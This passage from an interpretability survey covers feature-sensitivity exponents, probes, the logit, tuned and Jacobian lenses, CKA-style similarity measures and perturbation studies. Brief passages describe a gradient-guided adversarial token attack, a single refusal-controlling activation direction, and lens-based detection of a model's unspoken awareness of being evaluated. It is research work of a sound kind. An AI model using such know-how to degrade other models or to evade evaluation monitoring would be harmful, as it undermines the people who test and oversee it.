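An exponent above 2 removes this obstacle but does not guarantee that features are the most sensitive directions when they overlap heavily. For the same three features at $p = 3$, the sum is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 in a direction 30 degrees away from it. At $p = 6$, the values are 1.03 and 0.84, so the features are the most sensitive directions. A smaller exponent is enough when the features are nearly perpendicular.

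### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction. Their 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts (such as wealth, tense and honesty), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The other candidates are MELBO directions and the 33 SAE directions most active in a sample of web text. The controls are isotropic random directions, random-difference directions and the leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The last column below gives the extra rotation for an equal mixture, calculated from each mean exponent.

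| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Increase in the sine for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

All three kinds of candidate feature have means above 2, although the interval for MELBO only just excludes 2. The MELBO result is also less surprising than the others. MELBO searches for peaks in the response, so turning away from a MELBO direction should usually lower the response, whether or not the direction is a feature.

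The random controls would probably give an exponent near 2 in any network. A mixture of two isotropic random directions is itself an isotropic random direction, so on average it breaks the plateau at the same angle as its components. Random-difference directions behave almost the same way, since each already averages 30 unrelated differences. These controls show that the fitting procedure does not produce high exponents by itself, but they cannot show what makes contrastive directions special.

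Principal components are a more informative control, because a mixture of two of them is not generally another principal component. Their exponent is still close to 2. High variance alone therefore does not explain the exponents of contrastive and SAE directions, though it may explain much of a direction's overall sensitivity, which $p$ does not measure.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with perturbations at layers 5, 10 and 20, with straight steps instead of rotations, with halved and doubled thresholds, and with starting activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation. They tested SAE directions only in Gemma, at one layer with one SAE.

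In another test, they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. It had to end near 2, for the reason given above, but the steady fall shows that the effect depends on how closely the directions match the contrastive ones.

An exponent of 2.4 can arise without sharp thresholds. Suppose steps along two directions change perpendicular parts of a late activation, and each change grows as its step size to the power 1.2. Steps of $a$ and $b$ then produce an L2 response of $\sqrt{a^{2.4} + b^{2.4}}$, so $p = 2.4$. The network would suppress small changes only slightly, far less than the function $g$ does. The result supports selective suppression along particular directions, but this suppression is weak, at least along the directions tested.

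### A network with known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so measuring its exponents cannot test whether the method works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead tested it on a small denoising network, a design from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). The input is a long list of numbers, two of them 1 and the rest 0, with random noise added. The network should return the list without the noise. Its hidden layer is narrower than the input, so it has to process the entries in superposition. Each entry is one feature, and all the feature directions are known.

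The hidden units apply $\tanh^3$, which is very flat near zero and so suppresses small signals much more than large ones. An input of 0.1 gives 0.001, while an input of 1 gives 0.44, about 450 times as much. For larger inputs, the output levels off below 1.

Vaintrob trained such networks and found that their encoder weights clustered around 0 and roughly ±1.5. When the hidden layer was narrower than the input, the pattern of zeros and signs looked random. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the encoder weights randomly to 0, 1 or −1 instead of training them, and used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder. They tuned only the overall input and output scales and the share of nonzero weights. Their hidden layer had 1,024 units, and the input had 4, 8 or 16 times as many entries.

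Along the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest for the network with the most features per unit. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. In one network, the plateau ended after a step of 4.1 along one feature, 4.3 along another, 4.7 along an equal mixture of the two, and 5.9 along random directions.

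The researchers infer that the true features of language models could have much higher exponents than the roughly 2.3 they typically measured, because contrastive directions only approximate those features. The measurements fit a true exponent of 2.4 equally well. The toy network also starts with a strongly thresholding activation function, and it differs from a language model in its depth and its binary features. The experiment shows that the method can detect selective suppression. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on the exact values.

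### Other explanations

A network could learn to be robust without correcting interference, because similar texts need similar predictions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might arise this way, but point out that general robustness alone does not explain why pure directions are more sensitive than their mixtures.

The source of the errors is also uncertain. Even a network with fewer features than dimensions could benefit from suppressing weak or irrelevant signals. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* describes a different kind of correction, in which a layer counteracts part of what the previous one added. It proposes that this happens because layers add several candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. Such filtering might also favour strong individual features over mixtures. An exponent above 2 is therefore better evidence for selective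 suppression than for computation in superposition.

Another possibility is that real activations lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that later layers push perturbed activations back towards it. Perturbations off the surface would then shrink, while those along it would persist. Under this explanation, the network would not need fixed feature directions.

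If activations lie on a circle around the origin, a small vertical step from (1, 0) follows the circle and a horizontal step leaves it. At (0, 1), the reverse is true. A network that returned activations to the circle would respond to a vertical step at (1, 0) but cancel it at (0, 1), so the directions it is sensitive to would vary from point to point.

The existing results count somewhat against strong curvature of this kind. The same contrastive directions had exponents above 2 whether the starting activations came from web pages, encyclopedia articles in two languages, or code. But the published exponents come from medians over 30 prompts, which could hide differences between prompts, and a manifold might be nearly flat along these directions. Measuring the exponent separately at each starting activation would show whether the sensitive directions change from one activation to another.

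### High exponents without features

Measuring the exponent takes a few ordinary prompts and no labelled data. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to use it to find features, by searching for directions with the highest $p$. In preliminary experiments, the search returned directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They now regard an exponent above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

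A follow-up test cast doubt even on the claim that it is necessary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the method to J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that assigns a direction in activation space to each token in the vocabulary. They tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. English words were harder to test because only one pair met the usual limit on similarity. Contrastive directions in the same model again had exponents above 2, but the J-lens directions did not appear privileged. Other evidence suggests that J-lens works well, so the result lowered the researchers' confidence in both J-lens and their own method.

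## Linear probes and lenses

The J-lens directions that failed the exponent test come from a lens, one of the two main tools researchers use to read activations. A lens converts an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. The other tool, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property. Both can pick up information that later layers ignore, so finding a property in an activation does not show that the model uses it.

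### Training and testing a linear probe

To train a probe for French text, a researcher runs the model on French and English passages and saves one activation $h$ from each. The probe computes

$$p(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities. The model's own weights stay fixed. A cheaper method skips training and uses the contrastive direction between the two groups as $w$.

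A linear probe's accuracy on its training passages is little evidence that the model represents the property being probed, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can generally fit any labels for up to 4,097 activations, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on new passages. But a probe for parts of speech can do well on new passages by memorising that words such as "dog" are nouns, whether or not the model represents nouns as a group.

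Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is just memorising words. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 96% accuracy. If it also predicts the random labels with 93% accuracy, it could have learned almost any labelling of words. If it predicts them with only 60% accuracy, the activations probably group words by part of speech, though later layers may not use that grouping.

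### A readable direction without an effect

A two-dimensional example shows how reading and causal effect can separate. Let a property $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the activation be

$$h = (y + \varepsilon,\; 3y),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The later layers compute the logit $z = 2h_1$ and ignore the second coordinate. A probe that reads the second coordinate is always right, while one that reads the first is right 84% of the time. Training will therefore put almost all of the probe's weight on the coordinate that has no effect.

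For the activation (1, 3), $z = 2$ and the output probability is 0.88. Changing the activation to (1, −3) reverses the probe's reading but doesn't affect $z$. Changing it to (−1, 3) instead lowers $z$ to −2 and the output probability to 0.12, while the probe's reading stays the same.

The difference between the two group means is (2, 6). Subtracting this vector from an activation changes the output, but only the first coordinate has an effect, and it accounts for 10% of the vector's squared length. A change in output therefore does not show that the model uses the whole direction.

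### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labelled examples of a property that the researcher has thought of in advance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. It applies the model's last steps directly to an intermediate activation:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. The method ignores the remaining layers, which is reasonable near the output, but earlier layers may store a concept along a direction that later layers rotate. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) recounts that Belrose and colleagues found logit-lens readings unreliable in early layers and useless for some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

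Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final next-word probabilities. It predicts the output well but tends to miss the intermediate steps. On a prompt for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network. In that model's early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

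### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the skipped layers with their average response to a small perturbation:

$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{t' \ge t}$$

The perturbed activation is at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, and the response is in the last layer, $L$, at the same or a later position $t'$. The angle brackets stand for an average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the J-lens multiplies it by this matrix and decodes the result as the logit lens would:

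$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$ Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly when the activation makes the model more likely to use it at some point, even if it is an unlikely next word.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation. A J-lens vector therefore works like a linear probe that is computed from derivatives instead of trained on labelled examples.

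Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known but unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens recovered these steps best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both other lenses even when averaged over only 10 prompts. The J-lens's readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

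### Swapping lens coordinates

The derivatives describe tiny perturbations, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens vectors with large ones. To exchange a concept $s$ for a concept $t$, they form a matrix $V$ from the two J-lens vectors and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the two coefficients $c$ for which $Vc$ is closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them, so coefficients of 5 and 1 become 1 and 5. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors does not change. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top prediction from 8 to 6.

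Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another experiment applied the same swap, such as France for China, to different questions about the same subject. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Some failures therefore occurred because the change was too small, but nearly half of the swaps failed even at double the size. Failures were most common when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the activation.

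Gurnee and colleagues also split ordinary probe directions into two parts. To get a direction for each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the mean for all the concepts. They approximated each direction by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients. They call this sum the direction's J-space component, and they swapped it and the remainder separately in 90 two-step prompts.

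| What the swap changes | Share of the probe's variance | Answers that follow the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two concepts | not applicable | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

This resembles the two-dimensional example, where a tenth of the squared length had all of the effect. But the remainder has some effect too, most of which disappears when the J-space coordinates are held fixed. Later layers therefore seem to convert part of the remainder into the J-space before using it. The comparison also favours the J-space somewhat, because the J-lens selects directions that affect the output. That selection alone would not explain why replacing an unspoken intermediate concept leads to the correct new answer.

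A direction that a lens can read may affect the model's output on one task but not on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the task. Swapping the Spanish direction for the French one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

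The network's response to changes in a concept is also far from linear. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, activations in early layers moved in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, activations stayed near those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the mixture changed, much like the jumps between prompts described earlier. A lens with one fixed matrix per layer cannot reproduce this switch, but it can show which side of it an activation is on.

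### How readings change with the input

Random noise is a weak test of a probe. If the probe's weight vector $w$ has length 1, a random step of 34 units in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the output by only $34/\sqrt{4096} = 0.53$. If the output is 3 for French and −3 for English, such a step would almost never change the predicted language, but a step of just over 3 units along $-w$ would turn "French" into "English". Rephrasing a prompt or moving to another dataset can shift many activations in the same direction, so a probe that withstands noise may still fail on new text.

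*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows that a lens reading can predict a model's behavior much better on some datasets than on others. The researchers used the J-lens to predict whether a model would emit a marker linked to evaluation awareness, the recognition that a conversation is a test. They took the reading at the start of the assistant's turn, where their linear probes worked best. A score based on an extended word list had an AUROC of 0.82 on WildChat, 0.78 on BBH, 0.66 on EvalAwareBench and 0.52, close to chance, on Triggers. The choice of words also mattered. Anthropic's original readout had an AUROC of 0.68 on WildChat, and its median over the four benchmarks was 0.53, compared with 0.72 for the extended list.

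A lens can give different readings of the same text depending on the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model had to continue a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers. When it had to state the length of a line, the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions in one passage. The model used the width in both tasks, so information can be present even when the lens does not show it.

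### What an average Jacobian represents

The average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that go into it, as Ostrow and colleagues found for singular values. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead finds a linear map for a single input that reproduces the computation almost exactly. But a map that reproduces an output does not necessarily predict how that output responds to a perturbation. For example, holding one factor of $x^2 = x \cdot x$ fixed at 3 gives the linear map $3x$. At $x = 3$, this map returns the correct value, 9, but its slope is 3, whereas the derivative of $x^2$ is 6.

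Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average Jacobian with ordinary linear regression. Let $y = f(h)$ be the later activation, averaged over the current and future positions. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If $h$ is Gaussian, this slope equals the average Jacobian by Stein's lemma, so the J-lens would also be the best linear summary of how later activations depend on earlier ones.

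The average derivative and the regression slope can differ greatly when the inputs are not Gaussian, especially on activation plateaus. For example, $f(x) = \tanh(5x)$ is nearly flat except around zero. If $x$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the regression slope are both about 0.79. If $x$ is always close to 1 or −1, the regression slope is still about 1 because it reflects the difference between the two plateaus, but the average derivative is only 0.0009. The J-lens can still find a useful direction when the derivatives are small, because its final normalisation removes the overall scale. But it could score a concept too low if that concept's activations usually lie in flatter regions than those of other concepts.

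Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian because a few of their entries are extremely large. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from nonlinearity grew with the number of layers between the activation and the output. They suggest that this explains the noisy readings in early layers.

Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions and found that a small share of the pairs dominated the average. Many of these pairs were close together or shared an influential position. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the average number of layer-and-position cells showing the right intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, it fell to 16.5, so weaker pairs also carry useful information.

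Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens handles the averaging problem differently. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the averages using weights that can be negative. It chooses the weights based on how well the lens reads known intermediate steps. This requires labelled examples, so the J++-lens loses one advantage of the original method, which needs none.

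### Large, steady and consistent effects

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian from an activation in context $c$ to the final-layer activation $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the average Jacobian $J$ satisfies

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

with

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Kv\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Kv\|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}Kv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv\|}.$$

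The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and context coherence $\rho_c$ is high if it is the same in different texts.

Suppose a perturbation along $v$ changes one output coordinate by 4 and 2 at the next two tokens of one text, and by 2 and −4 in another. The average size of these effects is 3. The averages within the two texts are 3 and −1, whose mean size is 2, so $\rho_\tau = 2/3$. The average of all four effects is 1, so $\rho_c = 1/2$. This overall average equals the product 3 × 2/3 × 1/2. A direction that always changed the output by 1.5 would rank higher in the lens than $v$, although its typical effect is half as large.

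The formula holds by definition, since the denominators cancel, but whether its factors explain what the lens finds in practice has to be tested. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses to Wikipedia text in four open models and measured the factors on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. The leading lens directions scored highest on all three factors, and scores fell steadily down the ranking, so the preference carries over to other kinds of text. However, the researchers tested only one layer and one range of token distances in each model.

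They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences whose hidden states they could control. In one task, three hidden states persisted from one token to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the lens ranked them from most to least persistent in every run. In another task, the states moved around a ring of eight positions at different speeds. The lens ranked slower states higher, as predicted, in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer.

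None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost all of the activation variance or almost none of it. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of activation variance.

The analysis may also help explain the failed exponent test. The J-lens vector for a word is a weighted sum of the directions that remain after averaging, so it could combine several directions that the model uses separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's method would not single out such a mixture, even one that is useful for reading and swapping concepts.

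### Independent tests of the J-lens

An independent replication on GPT-2 small and medium found no benefit from the J-lens. In GPT-2 small, the model's own next token ranked lower under the J-lens than under the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The original paper also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token. In checks of the replication's code, replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the measured effects of small perturbations.

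The J-lens also gave lower probabilities to the tokens one to five places ahead, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small and 5 to 7 in GPT-2 medium. This failure is more serious because the J-lens includes effects on later tokens. But the replication did not test whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate steps, which is a different task from predicting the text that follows. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The results count against the J-lens as a general way to decode small models, but they provide little evidence about its use for finding intermediate steps in large ones.

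In the replication, leaving the first 32 positions of each prompt out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so a few unusual positions can distort the average. With only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ kept, the J-lens had the better rank at 7 of 11 layers, but the apparent improvement came from common tokens such as commas, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts. Rank scores can reward guessing common tokens, so they need controls, as probe accuracy does.

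Other comparisons are mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched for suppressed content in Minerva-7B. In early layers, the J-lens alone detected it in six prompts and the logit lens alone in four. In the middle layers, the counts were four and none. If the lenses were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The paper found the J-lens more useful for reading than for intervening, whereas Barez and colleagues see intervention as one of its advantages over the other lenses.

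Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to find words that name a hidden behaviour in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They decoded directions from the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the median rank over layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings.

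Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary that Anthropic published. He reports that his team reproduced some of the paper's findings in Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted to only 25 prompts. He attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens, since versions restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

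Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the swaps. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, replacing France might change the answer without an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues' strongest evidence against this is that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. But on some prompts in Qwen, Nanda's team found both kinds of swap about equally effective, so the simpler explanation remains possible there.

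Nanda recommends the J-lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review reported a test that supports this caution. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new examples at detecting when a model silently followed a hint, while a classifier that only weighted the words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

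## How changed inputs alter hidden states layer by layer

To see how a typo or a rephrased question affects a model, researchers run the model on the original and the changed text and compare the hidden states (also called activations) at every layer to find where the two runs differ most. Studies from 2026 also looked for the layers where undoing the difference restores the correct answer, and these were often not the layers where the runs differed most.

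### Four ways to compare two sets of activations

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest measure, cosine divergence, which is the cosine distance between the average activations of the two texts. Averaging over all tokens allows comparisons between texts of different lengths, but it dilutes local changes. Suppose the average activation of a 50-token prompt has length 40, and one token's activation moves by 40 units at a right angle to that average. The average then moves by 0.8 units and turns by 1.1 degrees, so the divergence is 0.0002.

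Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed its linear form for neural networks:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is the activation for one input, with each column's mean subtracted. CKA is high when inputs that resemble each other in one set also resemble each other in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating a whole set or multiplying it by a constant does not change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two separately trained networks do not share axes. Within one network it is a drawback, because the later weights are fitted to features in particular directions. If a perturbation rotated every activation by 90 degrees in the same way, CKA would still be 1.

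CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose the activations consist of two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1, and a perturbation replaces the small one with unrelated noise of the same variance. Per input, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, while $Y^\top X$ has entries 100 and 0. Therefore

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999.$$

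If the later layers read only the small feature, the perturbation has destroyed everything they use, and CKA has fallen by a ten-thousandth.

Procrustes distance is less extreme in this respect. It rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*.$$

$Q$ is any orthogonal matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually scale both sets to $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$ first, so $d^2$ runs from 0 to 2. In the example, $d^2$ is $2 - 2 \times 100/101 \approx 0.02$, or 1% of the maximum. This percentage is small, but it is a hundred times the drop in CKA because Procrustes distance does not square the variances.

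Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a single set, namely the number of directions in which it spreads out locally. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator takes, for each of $N$ activations, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest one. If $\mu_i$ is this ratio for activation $i$, the estimate is

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

For points along a line, the median ratio is 2. In ten dimensions it is 1.07, because most of the space around a point lies far from it, so its nearest neighbours are all about equally distant.

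| Measure | What it compares | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine divergence | Two averaged activations | A change of length |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between inputs | A common rotation, shift or rescaling |
| Procrustes distance (centred and scaled) | Positions after the best rotation | A common rotation, shift or rescaling |
| Intrinsic dimension | The local shape of each set | Any movement that keeps the shape |

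### Problems with CKA

A few extreme activations can determine the whole score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when a group $S$, containing a share $\rho \le 1/2$ of the inputs, moves away from the rest. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the changed set approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

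Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the group before it moves, and $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes. The participation ratio $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activations use. For 10,000 activations with $D = 25$, if one activation of typical length moves and the other 9,999 stay fixed, the limit is 0.0005.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved one class's activations in the last hidden layer without crossing the borders of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and moved activations fell to almost 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to produce CKA values of their choice while keeping its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all layers look alike and 85.4% after they made them look different.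 They also made the map of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect such maps, but hidden states in language models do have a few entries with extreme values, so outliers are a practical problem for CKA.

The score also depends on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard formula tends towards 1 when dimensions outnumber inputs, even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. For Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $p$ dimensions, the score is roughly $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. The bias is smaller for real activations because they vary along fewer directions. A debiased formula corrects for it.

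CKA can also fall when no information is lost. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), a lossless relabelling lowered CKA but did not change mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

Usama and Chang (2026) showed in *The System Prompt Illusion* that a small perturbation $E$ lowers CKA by at most about $2\|E\|_F^2/\|X^\top X\|_F$. Halving the perturbation quarters this limit. Any smooth score that peaks when two sets are identical has a similar quadratic limit near its peak.

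Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, to study system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's text. For 17 language models and 20 prompts, they counted the layers where CKA similarity to a run without a system prompt fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts such as "Shakespearean actor" changed 50% of layers on average, while safety instructions changed 7%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply.

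CKA may explain part of that contrast. It subtracts column means, which removes any vector that a prompt adds equally to all tokens. Such a vector could still affect behaviour, since Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses. A linear probe would also read a common shift easily, and Usama and Chang's probes identified the type of prompt at every layer. Models with more affected layers changed their answers more (a rank correlation of 0.76), so CKA reflects something relevant to behaviour, but a high score doesn't rule out a strong effect.

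### Typos, random words and chosen words

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of noise to 300 Wikipedia passages and measured outputs and activations. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 model with 30% of the text affected. Output divergence is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and noisy text, divided by the length of the longer continuation. Prediction error is the average negative log-likelihood per token.

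| Noise | Output divergence | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The two measures rank the perturbations differently. Random characters change the continuation most, while random tokens cause the largest prediction error. When half of the characters are replaced, the prediction error falls to 6.73, although the continuations differ more than before. One possible reason is that random characters break words into many short tokens, so the error is averaged over a different set of tokens.

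CKA between clean and noisy activations was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Chan and colleagues removed the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA, which reduces the influence of extreme entries. But a misspelt word often splits into more tokens than the correct one, so the fortieth token of the noisy text may belong to a different word from the fortieth token of the clean text. When this happens, low CKA partly reflects this misalignment. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens constant.

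Heavy character noise and typos lowered intrinsic dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation did.

Random edits may reveal little about the worst case, so Chan and colleagues also chose edits to do as much harm as possible. Their method follows HotFlip, a 2018 attack. At each randomly selected position, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each vocabulary token would raise the model's loss, then tries the top 50 and keeps the most harmful. The control puts a random token at the same position. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested. With up to 30% of tokens changed, the prediction error was 11.03 for chosen tokens and 8.52 for random ones in GPT-2 small, and 9.80 and 8.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-2 small, the only model whose activations they compared in this way, chosen tokens also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension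 more than random ones did.

It is less clear how much the gradient contributes. In GPT-2 small, the attack reached a prediction error of 8.91 with a shortlist of one token, not far above random replacement, and 11.65 with 100 candidates. Replacing a token is a large step in embedding space, so the gradient's linear estimate can easily fail, and much of the attack's strength seems to come from trying many candidates. A control that tried 50 random tokens and kept the one that gave the highest error would separate the gradient's contribution from the effect of trying many candidates.

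### The first layer where predictions differ

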